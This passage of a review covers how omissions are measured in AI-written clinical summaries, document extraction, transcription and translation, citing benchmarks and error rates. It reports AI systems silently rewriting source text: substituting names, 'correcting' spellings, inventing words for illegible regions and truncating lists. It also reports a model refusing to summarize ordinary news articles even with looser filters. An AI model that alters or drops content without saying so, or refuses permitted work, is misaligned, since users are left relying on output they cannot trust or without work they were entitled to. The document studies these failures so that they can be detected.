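| Source documents | Sentences per document | Sentences flagged | Omissions missed, average per document | Documents with any omission missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 26% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 29% | 5.7% | 12% |
| Hospital notes, public collection | 115 | 62% | 10.4% | 63% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 72% | 7.4% | 56% |
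| Hospital notes, private collection | 359 | 66% | 9.1% | 94% |

The last two columns differ because the guarantee limits the average share of omissions missed, and a long record can have many omissions. For the private hospital notes, a clinician would have to read about 236 flagged sentences per patient, and 94% of the summaries would still have at least one omission that CARE had not flagged. A hospital that cannot tolerate a single missed omission would need a different loss, which Bedi and colleagues expect would require flagging substantially more of the source.

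"True omission" here also means an omission labelled by GPT-5, with a human-written summary as a guide. When Bedi and colleagues rescored 15 of the conversations against doctors' labels, CARE missed 6.7% of omissions according to one doctor and 21.0% according to the other. The sample is small, but 21.0% is above the limit. A hospital can calibrate on its own clinicians' labels instead of GPT-5's, but it would still have to decide which clinician's to use.

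In a preliminary trial, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's flags. With the flags, the share of omissions that either the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in review time. That share includes flagged omissions that the clinician ignored. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which was not statistically significant. An automated check of the edited summaries found similar reductions in omissions with and without CARE, so the trial did not show that the flags made the final summaries more complete.

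### Learning salience from past summaries

Rating every sentence with a language model is expensive, and longer records cost more. *OmitEHR*, from November 2026, moves most of that work to a one-time training stage. Clinicians have written hospital summaries for decades, and each summary shows which parts of the record the clinician thought worth including.

The Stanford researchers collected 5,000 admissions from a large academic medical centre, with 2.9 million sentences in total. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the clinician's own account of that hospital stay and labelled it as absent, indirectly reflected or directly stated. A much smaller model then learned to predict, from the record alone, whether a clinician would include the sentence's content. For a new patient, it ranks every sentence in the record by that probability. A large language model then checks only the top K sentences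 against the AI-written summary:

candidate omissions = top K sentences by salience ∩ sentences the summary does not cover

The symbol ∩ means that a sentence must be in both groups. The researchers set K to 100, so the number of coverage checks stays the same regardless of the record's length. Checking one summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the model that judged coverage. Having the same models rate every sentence for importance raised the cost to between $0.16 and $0.87. Labelling the 5,000 admissions cost about $678.

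Two board-certified clinicians then reviewed AI-written summaries of 25 admissions. For each summary, they saw the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions from OmitEHR and ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini rated importance, without knowing which pipeline each came from. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.32 from the other pipeline. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.84 and 0.68, respectively. The top-ranked candidate did about equally well in both pipelines, so OmitEHR's advantage came from the list as a whole.

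The review measured how many of the candidates were real omissions, but not how many real omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission to find them. Every candidate came with a short AI-written explanation of its context, and no known non-omissions were mixed in, so it is unclear how readily the clinicians would have confirmed a false candidate.

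The cut-off at 100 itself causes misses. In a separate test on 750 admissions, the top 100 sentences included only 52% of the sentences labelled salient, and OmitEHR never checks lower-ranked sentences for coverage. The figure may overstate the loss, because hospital notes are repetitive and a lower-ranked sentence may repeat a fact already in the top 100. A hospital can raise the cut-off, but it must then run more checks, and its clinicians may have more candidates to read.

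The training labels are another weak point. On 300 sentences, GPT-5-mini's labels agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians (kappas of 0.45 and 0.41), while the clinicians agreed more with each other (0.65). This affects one of the paper's main results, that OmitEHR predicts salience better than GPT-5-mini does when asked directly. OmitEHR's AUROC was 0.828 and GPT-5-mini's was 0.806, but both were scored against the kind of labels OmitEHR was trained on. Against the clinicians' labels, GPT-5-mini scored higher, 0.857 to 0.820, although the difference was not significant. The blinded review is therefore better evidence for OmitEHR than the prediction scores are.

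### Whether past habits hide present omissions

A model that learns which facts matter from clinicians' summaries may also learn to treat facts that clinicians wrongly leave out as unimportant. This risk is serious because the clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues checked often left out facts.

Occasional lapses in the summaries a model learns from should do little damage. Suppose 95% of summaries mention a new blood thinner and a tired doctor forgets it in the rest. The model learns that blood thinners usually belong in a summary, so it would rank a sentence mentioning one highly for the next patient. It could then catch an omission that the doctor would have made too.

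OmitEHR can miss facts that clinicians and the summarizing system both habitually leave out. Suppose that clinicians at the hospital almost never mention that a patient has nobody at home to help, even when this decides whether the patient can manage after discharge. The model would give sentences that do mention it a low score, so they would rarely reach the top 100. If the summarizing system had learned the same habit from similar documents, it would leave the fact out and OmitEHR would not flag it. Adding more admissions from the same hospital would only make the model more confident in those low scores.

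The published results cannot show how often this happens. *OmitEHR* acknowledges that its labels inherit the limits of clinicians' summaries, and the blinded review covered only candidates that the system had already ranked highly. The review does show that the habits are useful on the whole, since both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 admissions. To test this directly, clinicians could read whole records, mark what the AI-written summary should have included, and then check whether some kinds of fact fall below the cut-off more often than others.

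A similar objection applies to CARE, because GPT-5 used human-written summaries as a guide when it labelled importance. MED-OMIT avoids it by reasoning from the diagnosis, but depends on GPT-4's medical judgment instead. A hospital could also keep a short list of facts, such as allergies and living arrangements, that must reach the coverage check whatever their rank.

### Changing one fact in the source

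COVERAGE-TRACE, also from November 2026, leaves salience aside and tests coverage by experiment. Karkehabadi and colleagues reason that changing a fact in the source should make the summary a worse match for it if the summary contains that fact, and should have less effect if the summary omits it.

They measure the match with a language model's own probabilities. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers give the model the source, feed it the finished summary one token at a time, and record how probable it found each token. The model writes nothing, and it need not be the model that produced the summary. The average log-probability over the T tokens of summary S, given source X, is:

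ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(token t | X, earlier tokens of S)

They then replace the chosen fact f in the source with a plausible alternative, keep the summary exactly as it was, and calculate the drop:

Δ(S; f) = ℓ(S | original source) − ℓ(S | altered source)

A large drop suggests that the summary covers the fact, and a small one suggests an omission. The full method averages the drop over up to three replacements so that the result depends less on any one of them.

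One of their sources is a meeting at which someone reported that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. The complete summary includes "nearly three quarters", while the faulty one has "a large share". The researchers replaced the fraction in the source with "two thirds", "one half" and "one third". With made-up numbers, the complete summary's average might fall from −1.50 to −1.60, a drop of 0.10, and the faulty one's from −1.55 to −1.57, a drop of 0.02. The difference between the two drops, 0.08, is close to the 0.081 they measured.

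They tested the method on 80 such pairs of summaries, using four openly available models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825. The best competing method, which used a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another, reached 0.640. Several of the competing methods were the researchers' own adaptations, so the originals might have done better. An automated check found faults in how 12 of the 80 pairs were built, but removing those pairs hardly changed the results.

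The effect depends on changing the right fact. When the researchers used alterations meant for other examples, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, and deleting an unrelated passage gave results close to chance. Deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it, so a carefully chosen replacement may not be necessary.

Rewording is a much bigger problem. A summary that covers a fact often repeats the source's words, so changing those words can make the summary less probable even when the meaning stays the same. In one example, replacing "simple" with "complex" in the source affected the complete summary more than the faulty one, as it should, but replacing it with "straightforward" affected the faulty summary more. Karkehabadi and colleagues measured the effect of harmless rewordings and subtracted it from the effect of changing the fact. The version of the method with one replacement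 per fact had an AUROC of 0.713 to 0.779 before this adjustment. With it, AUROC was 0.591 to 0.624 on the 76 pairs that had a usable rewording. Much of the original signal therefore seems to come from shared wording, and the remaining signal is no better than that of the simpler method, which scored 0.640.

COVERAGE-TRACE also needs someone to name the fact in advance. An auditor who can do that could instead ask a language model whether the summary contains it. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2's answers to that question closely matched human judgments. Karkehabadi and colleagues tried direct checks that did poorly, but those checks used small models on pairs that differed by only a few words. They did not test a leading 2026 model on the same pairs, which would show whether COVERAGE-TRACE is worth the added complexity.

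For the clerk with the Polish statement, the method could confirm that the arson threat is missing, but only if somebody had already suggested looking for a threat. A salience model like OmitEHR's could supply the facts to test, but it would first need to be trained on thousands of police statements with good human-written summaries.

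## How are missing and altered passages measured in document extraction and transcription?

Extraction and transcription don't require judging which content is important, so a program can count what is missing by comparing the output with a correct version. But the usual scores don't reveal some serious losses, such as a list that stops halfway or a page missing the word "not".

### Records and fields

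An extraction system usually fills in a schema, a list of the fields the user wants, and returns one record for each item it finds. Suppose an accountant wants five details about each of 200 creditors in a bankruptcy filing, or 1,000 values in all. One system returns 120 creditors with every detail correct. Another returns all 200 but leaves every address blank. Two measures describe these losses:

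- record recall = records found / records in the source
- field recall = correct values found / values in the source, often counted only over the records found

The truncated list has a record recall of 60% and a field recall of 100%, while the list without addresses has a record recall of 100% and a field recall of 80%. Judged by field recall alone, the truncated list looks better, even though it is missing 400 values and the other list is missing only 200.

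The gap also appears in practice. *LitCurate* (2026), which describes a system for building scientific databases, reports a test on 220 records from 50 papers about how minerals deep in the Earth respond to pressure. The model with the best field scores had a field recall of 99.4% but found only 89.1% of the records. The 24 records it missed did not affect its field recall.

To calculate either measure, a program must first pair each extracted record with its counterpart in the answer key. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) ignores the order of the records and chooses the pairing with the fewest mismatched values. Unpaired records in the answer key lower recall, and unpaired records in the output lower precision. Under these rules, a wrong value in a single field lowers both equally, so a gap between precision and recall points to dropped or extra records.

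### What an empty field means

If the output has no telephone number for a creditor, a reader can't tell from the blank alone whether the filing lacked one or the system failed to read a smudged number, overlooked a clear one, or declined to report it.

*HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset on a method of coating surfaces with metal powder, shows how this ambiguity enters a database. A language model extracted the experiments from published articles and sometimes left fields out. *HUGO-CS* acknowledges that the article may not have reported a missing detail, or the model may have missed it. When the model reported that an optional step had not taken place and omitted its details, the dataset treated them as empty. This is reasonable, but if the model was wrong about the step, the blanks hide the mistake.

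Some instructions make the problem worse. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of extraction from images, instructs models to enter "#" in a required text field if the information is missing or cannot be extracted. If the field has a fixed list of options and no default, the model is to enter the first option. An unreadable answer to "Tenant or owner?" would therefore come out as "tenant", and a search for blank fields would not find it.

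Benchmarks also score blanks differently. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in a separate benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, distinguish a field that the system marks as empty from one that it leaves out. They count an omission when the source has a value and the field is absent. Zhang and colleagues treat an absent field as empty and give credit if the source is also blank, so a system that skipped a blank field gets the same credit as one that checked it.

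A user could ask the model to give a reason for every blank, such as "not stated", "unreadable" or "withheld". But the model might give the wrong reason, and a refusal may not produce a blank at all. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a 2025 thread on Apple's developer forum, a news app developer describes switching Apple's language model to a mode with looser safety filters. Before the switch, a blocked article produced an error that the app could detect. Afterwards, the model often returned a sentence such as "the article contains unsafe content" instead of a summary.

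An Apple engineer replied that a program cannot always tell such a refusal from an answer. The app could catch refusals only by using guided generation, which makes the output follow a set structure. The engineer also warned the developer not to treat the model's explanation as an accurate error message.

A person reading that sentence would recognise an open refusal, but a program that counts filled fields would record a finished summary. If a later step then deleted anything that looked like a refusal, the article would disappear from the app without notice. Someone would have to check a sample of the discarded documents to find it.

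### Long documents and long lists

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. Some were vision-language models (VLMs), which accept images as well as text, and these had to produce the whole output in a single call. Others were coding agents, which could write programs and return to the document as often as they needed, or specialised extraction services. The scores below are F1, in percent, for six of the systems:

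| System | Up to 10 pages | 11–50 pages | Over 50 pages | Tables over 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus (service) | 96.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 95.9 |
| Reducto Deep Extract (service) | 94.2 | 80.5 | 92.0 | 95.3 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (agent) | 90.1 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 (agent) | 95.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (VLM) | 87.9 | 69.8 | 27.9 | 1.5 |
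| Qwen3.6 35B (VLM) | 93.1 | 84.8 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

On long documents, the systems mostly dropped whole records instead of misreading them. If every value returned from a document were correct, an F1 of 27.9% would mean a recall of about 16%. Zhang and colleagues blame context limits, which stop most systems from working through a long document in one pass. A system that can't resume where it left off stops early. The agents avoid much of this loss but cost 16 to 28 cents a page, against a cent or less for the two commercial VLMs, so a company processing millions of pages has a financial reason to choose a system that truncates.

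Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract, so LlamaExtract's first place deserves some caution. The collapse of the VLMs on long lists is better supported, because the researchers created the records first and then generated a document containing them, so the answer key is complete. For ordinary business documents, they started from values that several extraction systems agreed on. If all of those systems missed a fact, the key could wrongly mark it as absent.

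Extraction accuracy seems to depend more on how many values a model must write out than on how many pages it must read. Ferguson and colleagues gave six models loan agreements that averaged 137 pages and asked for only 13 fields. The four models that accepted files of that length got 81% to 87% of the fields right. The same four scored between 0% and 48% on research papers, which averaged only 42 pages but required the models to list every reference, often more than 100. On company filings with a 369-field schema, no model produced a valid output.

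Many of those failures were obvious because the model returned nothing or a file that a program could not open. Forcing the output to fit the schema lowered the share of valid outputs across the benchmark from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers' software rejected some schemas as too complex.

The results from Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on tasks that required only a few facts from a long document, but 1.5% on the enormous tables. In *ExStrucTiny* (2026), another extraction benchmark, open models got worse as requests included more values. Closed models stayed accurate at 50 or more values, but that is weak evidence of how they would perform on a table with thousands of rows.

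### Character error rate

Transcription has no records to count, so evaluators usually compare the output with a reference one character at a time. A program finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one text into the other. The character error rate (CER) is:

CER = (substituted + deleted + inserted characters) / characters in the reference

Dropping "not " from a 2,000-character page deletes four characters, including the space, and adds 4/2,000, or 0.2%, to the character error rate. Misreading four commas as full stops adds the same amount. Word error rate (WER) applies the formula to words, so on a 350-word page the missing "not" adds about 0.3%.

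Character error rate (CER) does reveal large gaps. A transcript that omits half the text on a page has a CER of about 50% for that page, but averaging over many pages can hide even a gap that large. Evaluators could report deletions separately, which would at least distinguish missing text from misread text.

As with the clinicians' notes, the human reference can be incomplete. In *CHURRO*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 50 pages from their collection of historical documents and found two where the human transcript left out part of the page.

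### Deliberately altered pages

Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) identifies letters from their shapes. A vision-language model (VLM) also uses what it has learned about which words are likely. This helps it read a blurred word but can lead it to replace an unusual word with a familiar one. A test on clean text rarely reveals this problem, because the likely word and the printed word are nearly always the same.

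Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, separated reading from rewriting. They took 1,455 passages from the web (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean) and altered about 5% of the characters in each. They rendered each altered passage as a clear, single-page document and used the altered text as the reference, so "correcting" a word counted as an error.

The researchers altered words in three ways. They scrambled the letters inside a word ("prbolem" for "problem"), substituted similar-looking letters ("stsndord" for "standard"), or used random letters ("xkpmewqi"). They did not scramble the Chinese text because it has no spaces between words. The general-purpose VLMs received the instruction "Extract all text from this document image. Output document text only." It did not mention errors in the text.

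The table shows how many percentage points each alteration added to a system's WER on the English pages. The last column gives the share of each system's errors on scrambled words in which it restored the original word.

| System | Type | Scrambled | Similar letters | Random letters | Errors restoring the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General VLM | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 | 0% |
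| docTR | Traditional OCR | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.11 | 0% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR VLM | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 | 16.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | OCR VLM | +1.40 | +1.10 | +0.21 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General VLM | +0.97 | +1.65 | +0.68 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | OCR VLM | +2.47 | +1.39 | +0.53 | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General VLM | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 | 24.0% |
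| Qwen3.5-4B | General VLM | +2.29 | +1.95 | +0.81 | 27.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | General VLM | +2.44 | +2.23 | +0.79 | 30.3% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | OCR VLM | +3.19 | +1.70 | +0.64 | 7.9% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR VLM | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 | 31.3% |
| Gemma4-E2B | General VLM | +3.44 | +3.13 | +1.13 | 35.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 | 46.4% |

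Lee and colleagues sometimes describe the figures in the last column as shares of all altered words, but their own error rates rule that out. olmOCR got only 4.8% of scrambled words wrong, so it restored about 2.8% of all scrambled words, or roughly one per page. That is still a problem when exact spelling matters, because the restored word looks normal.

Most of the additional errors were in unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on clean pages. On scrambled pages, it got 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong, about seven times the rate. An average scrambled page had about 16 errors in unaltered words and fewer than two in scrambled ones. The count combines replaced and deleted words, so it does not show how much text the model skipped.

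Lee and colleagues conclude that in all three languages, traditional OCR is the most robust type of system, followed by specialised VLMs and then general ones. Their English results broadly support this ranking, with Gemini 3 Flash as a clear exception. The Chinese and Korean results support it less well. On Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B became slightly more accurate on altered pages, while Gemma4-E2B's CER rose by 7.9 to 8.6 points. On Korean, random characters raised Tesseract's WER by 3.6 points and GPT-5.4-mini's by 3.1. Tesseract was the only traditional system tested in Chinese and Korean, and it already got 40% of words wrong on clean Korean pages.

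The scores also exclude pages on which a system failed completely, for example by refusing, returning almost nothing or repeating itself. This makes the comparison of altered and clean pages fairer, but it leaves out some of the largest omissions. Gemma4-E2B failed on 444 (30%) of its Chinese page images. Gemini 3 Flash's English scores cover only 456 of the 500 passages, although the paper's table of failures lists no English failures for it.

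To examine Qwen3-VL-4B more closely, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each page and asked the model to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of scrambled cases and 6.0% of cases with similar-looking letters, but never when the letters were random. Some of its layers gave altered words more attention than normal ones, so it had not simply overlooked them. Restoration depended on how the model represented the word internally. Of the 20 scrambled words it restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where this representation was closest to that of the original word. All 20 had seven letters or fewer, although 20 cases are too few to establish a firm cut-off.

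An explicit instruction not to correct anything reduced the added errors by roughly 30% to 50% in the two models tested, but both then made more mistakes on clean pages. Larger models read clean text better but did not consistently transcribe altered text more faithfully.

Lee and colleagues also ran tests on 150 real documents containing ten-character product codes. Reading the page with OCR software and passing the text to a language model gave a median F1 of 93.5%, compared with 68.6% for VLMs working directly from the image. The comparison is uneven because the OCR text went to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the VLMs were much smaller models.

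### Silent corrections in historical documents

Real archives naturally contain many odd spellings. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 18 system configurations on 175 pages of typewritten records, mostly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. They told systems that accepted instructions to preserve the spelling, invent nothing and write "[ilegible]" for unreadable text.

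Qwen 3.6 with reasoning had the lowest median character error rate (CER), 1.72%. It corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" as typed, so a historian cannot assume that the transcript's spelling is original or consistently modern. DocTR, a traditional system, did not correct spelling but misread more letters, with a median CER of 5.74%.

VLMs also changed facts by replacing the names of people and countries with different ones, even where the page was clearly legible, and by adding names to lists. Swapping one short name for another barely changes the CER, but a search for the original name will no longer find the page. In one example, most of the VLMs shown made up words for a region with no readable text, despite the "[ilegible]" instruction. Gardella and colleagues present these as examples and do not count how often each occurs.

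Some transcripts also skipped the beginning, middle or end of a page. Qwen's mean CER was 11.17%, far above its median, because it did very badly on a few pages. Someone choosing a system by its median would not see those failures.

A more accurate system can make errors that are harder to notice. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä et al., 2026) compared a Qwen vision-language model with TrOCR, a dedicated OCR model, on about 10,000 lines of historical English print. Qwen had the lower character error rate, 0.60% against 1.05%. But it changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and, more seriously, "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced". A spellchecker would accept both results. TrOCR also produced real words by mistake, but its errors more often resembled the printed letters.

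*Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* (Levchenko, 2025) measured how often models modernized individual letters. Eleven models transcribed 1,030 pages of Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. The lowest character error rate (CER) was 3.36%, but the models preserved the old letter ї only 2.1% to 30.3% of the time. They usually replaced it with і, which has one dot instead of two. The letter appeared about eight times per document in the earlier books, so getting every instance wrong would add only about half a percentage point to the CER of a 1,500-character page.

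Levchenko suspects the models made these replacements because they learned from modern editions of old books, but could not inspect the training data. Russia dropped several letters in a 1918 spelling reform, and publishers then reissued earlier works in the new spelling. Some models also made the opposite mistake and inserted medieval letters that Russian printers had abandoned before 1750. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this about once per document.

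To make such changes visible, Levchenko calculated a separate error rate for historical letters. It was 9.83% for the model with the 3.36% CER. An archive could do the same for names, dates or negations by marking them in the reference and scoring them separately.

### When a plain comparison is enough

If the source is already digital text and the output should match it word for word, a file-comparison program can find every missing or changed word, even small changes such as a corrected spelling or a softened insult. The program should ignore differences that do not matter, such as line breaks, but each rule for ignoring differences can also hide a real change. An archivist who converted both texts to modern spelling before comparing them would not see that "Antient" had become "Ancient".

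The same approach works for extraction when the answer key is reliable. Zhang and colleagues convert dates to a standard format, tidy the spacing and then require exact matches for nearly all values, with no LLM judge. Even without a full answer key, a row count can expose a truncated list. If a filing's stated total is 1,214 creditors and the output contains 1,000, at least 214 are missing. Matching totals do not prove that a list is complete, because a duplicated row can offset a missing one. Comparing account numbers or other unique identifiers avoids that problem. For items with a predictable format, such as telephone numbers, a program can find each one in the source text and check that it appears in the output.

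These checks require a complete, accurate text of the source. If a file extractor has already dropped a paragraph, comparing the output with the extracted text will not reveal the loss. For a scanned page, someone has to transcribe a sample by hand, or run a second system and inspect the places where the two systems disagree. That comparison will not reveal a faint line that both systems skip. Gardella and colleagues suggest that traditional OCR and VLMs may fail in different places, which would make them a useful pair, but have not tested this.

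## How are dropped passages found in a translation?

Finding a dropped passage in a translation takes someone who reads both languages, or a program that can match parts of the two texts by meaning. A file-comparison program cannot do this because the source and the translation share almost no words. A reader who sees only the English cannot do it either, because the text reads fluently and gives no hint of a gap.

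### How human annotators record an omission

People who grade machine translations often follow MQM, marking each error they find with a category and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of AI translations of memes, gives major errors a weight of 5 and minor ones a weight of 1.

With those weights, the insult and threat missing from the clerk's silent translation might count as one major omission, which would add 5 points, the same as five misplaced commas. An auditor checking for omissions therefore needs the count for each category as well as the total.

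Sanitization may fall into a different category from omission. *PAMT* (2026), which describes a method for training translation models, defines omission as the complete exclusion of source content and "under-translation" as a partial omission. Translating a threat to burn out a family as "threatened him" is under-translation by that definition, so a count of omissions alone would not include it.

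Annotators overlook omissions too. *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2022) gives examples of omissions that all three annotators of a set of news translations had missed. Some annotators had also stopped after marking five errors in a passage. When researchers grade a detector against labels like these, some of its "false alarms" are real omissions.

### Matching words and sentences

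A word aligner compares the embeddings of single words across the two languages. For each source word, the program finds the most similar word in the translation:

omission score = 1 − highest similarity to any word in the translation

If the closest match for the Polish word for "burn" has a similarity of 0.3, the word's omission score is 0.7, and the program flags it as possibly missing.

In a long document, a word aligner is more likely to falsely match an omitted word to one elsewhere in the translation. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, found that many false matches involved repeated names, small grammatical words and punctuation. Their method, CTFAlign, matches large blocks of the two texts, then repeatedly halves the blocks and searches only inside or near those that matched. They tested it on translations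 that professionals had annotated with MQM. For whole documents, its AUROC for detecting omitted words was 0.867 from English to German and 0.788 from Japanese to Chinese, up from 0.831 and 0.733 without the block search.

Language models are poor at aligning a text with its translation when they have to write out all the matches at once. Wastl and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini whole documents to align, and its error rate was above 0.93 (1 is the worst possible) in all six language pairs. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a single model call recovered only 71.5% of the alignment between Buddhist texts and their English translations. The model had to reproduce the entire English text in its answer, so a long document could exhaust the model's output limit, as a long table does in extraction.

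*Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) matches whole sentences instead. Its program, SEGALE, pairs the sentences of the two texts in the way that gives the lowest total penalty. Pairing sentences with different meanings adds a large penalty, and leaving a sentence unpaired adds a separate one. If the penalty for unpaired sentences is too high, the program pairs unrelated sentences and hides the gap, and if it is too low, the program leaves well-translated sentences unpaired. SEGALE starts with a high penalty for unpaired sentences and lowers it until the results suggest that too many are being left unpaired, then returns to the previous value.

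When the researchers deleted 10% of the sentences from a set of translations, SEGALE left only 5.8% unpaired, so it missed at least two fifths of the deletions. On the untouched translations, it left 0.7% unpaired. Sentence matching would probably also miss the gap in the clerk's translation, because the Polish sentence containing the threat lost only its second half in translation and still has a partner.

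### Testing the translation against a shortened source

Vamvas and Sennrich's method, contrastive conditioning, finds omissions without matching the source to the translation. It deletes a phrase from the source and checks whether the translation becomes more probable. If it does, the translation probably left that phrase out.

Their example is a German translation that omits "after landing". Suppose the English source is "Call your mother after landing" and the German output is "Ruf deine Mutter an", which means only "Call your mother". A grammar parser proposes phrases that might be missing, here "your mother" and "after landing". The program deletes each phrase in turn and gives a translation model the shortened English with the unchanged German. The score is the average log-probability of the German tokens, the same measure COVERAGE-TRACE applies to summaries.

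A complete translation would be "Ruf deine Mutter nach der Landung an", since German puts the second part of this verb at the end. Given the full English source, the model expects "nach" after "Mutter" and assigns "an" a low probability. The numbers below are made up:

| English source | Ruf | deine | Mutter | an | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call your mother after landing | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.83 |
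| Call your mother | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.28 |
| Call after landing | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.07 |

Deleting "after landing" raises the score from −0.83 to −0.28, so the program reports that phrase as an omission. Deleting "your mother" lowers the score, which suggests that the translation covers it.

The parser supplies the candidates for missing content, so this method, unlike COVERAGE-TRACE, doesn't need anyone to name that content in advance. It could find the missing arson threat even if nobody suspected there was one.

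Contrastive conditioning raises many false alarms. Vamvas and Sennrich tested it on single sentences, using the earlier annotators' labels as the correct answers. From English to German, 22% of its flags were right and it found 19% of the omissions. From Chinese to English, the figures were 26% and 62%. A rival system trained on artificial omissions was right in 40% to 50% of its flags but found fewer than 10% of the real omissions. Linguists also examined the phrases that contrastive conditioning had highlighted, and confirmed an omission in 36% of the English to German cases and 14% of the Chinese to English ones. That is good enough to help a translator who will check every flag, which is the use Vamvas and Sennrich suggest, but not to correct translations automatically.

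### Whether quality metrics react to omissions

Developers commonly judge translations with quality metrics, which are models trained on human ratings to give each translation a single score. In 2023, David Dale and colleagues released HalOmi, a dataset of human-labelled machine translations in 18 language directions, to test how well such tools detect invented and missing content.

In *M²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran two popular metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, on HalOmi. They compared them with a word aligner and with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, that estimated how much of the source each translation covered. The first three columns give average scores out of 100. The last two give the correlation with human labels, where 1 is perfect.

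| Method | No omission | Partial omission | Full omission | Correlation, all | Correlation, partial omissions excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIWI-XXL | 64.3 | 36.1 | 9.4 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| XCOMET | 79.5 | 52.9 | 16.1 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| WSPAlign (word aligner) | 69.3 | 51.2 | 25.6 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.0 | 60.5 | 8.7 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both gave partial omissions much lower scores on average, so Wang, Xu and colleagues overstate the problem a little when they say that quality metrics have a "systematic blind spot" for partial errors. An individual incomplete translation can still score well, however. Partial omissions lowered the correlation for all four methods, including the language model. The word aligner did better on omissions than KIWI-XXL and about as well as XCOMET, although the paper presents alignment as the weaker approach.

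In one example, a German notice asks people to recycle *only completely* emptied containers. A translation that dropped both words scored 69 on KIWI-XXL, while one that kept "only" scored 45. The lower-scoring translation also used the odd phrase "contribute emptied containers to recycling", so the metric may have been penalizing awkward English. A fluent translation with both words scored highest, at 77.

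*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests metrics on English sentences with the subject or object removed, such as "Then said to the family", which has no speaker. It reports that COMET, XCOMET and MetricX-24, all trained on human ratings, generally penalized the omissions. GEMBA, which prompts a GPT model for a score, did not, and neither did two older metrics that count words or characters shared with a reference translation.

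GEMBA may have penalized missing subjects even though its result was at or below zero. The researchers converted each metric's score changes to z-scores, which normally involves subtracting the metric's average change. A result at or below zero could therefore mean that GEMBA penalized a missing subject less than other errors.

A metric that detects a missing subject can still fail to detect a missing sentence. Wang, Ding and colleagues deleted one or two sentences from longer translations and found that MetricX-24 had "limited sensitivity" to the loss, even when the text was within the metric's length limit. This is probably because one sentence is a small part of a long passage. SEGALE avoids the problem by scoring each pair of sentences separately and giving every unpaired sentence the worst possible score.

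### How often language models drop text

Long documents are most at risk of dropped passages. Wang, Ding and colleagues report that missing and added sentences "rise sharply" with input length, and that many models with downloadable weights cannot translate documents as long as their advertised limits. In *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025), when Llama 3.1 8B translated whole documents in one go, its output for the ten longest was clearly shorter than the human translations. Splitting the documents into segments reduced the gap, whether the model translated each segment separately or as turns in one conversation.

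On short passages, most leading models now omit very little. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four models translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali in May 2026. They measured how far each AI translation was in meaning from three published human translations. A panel of three LLM judges then examined the 1,203 most distant translations and found 169 major errors. Omissions and truncations were the most common type, accounting for 52 of them.

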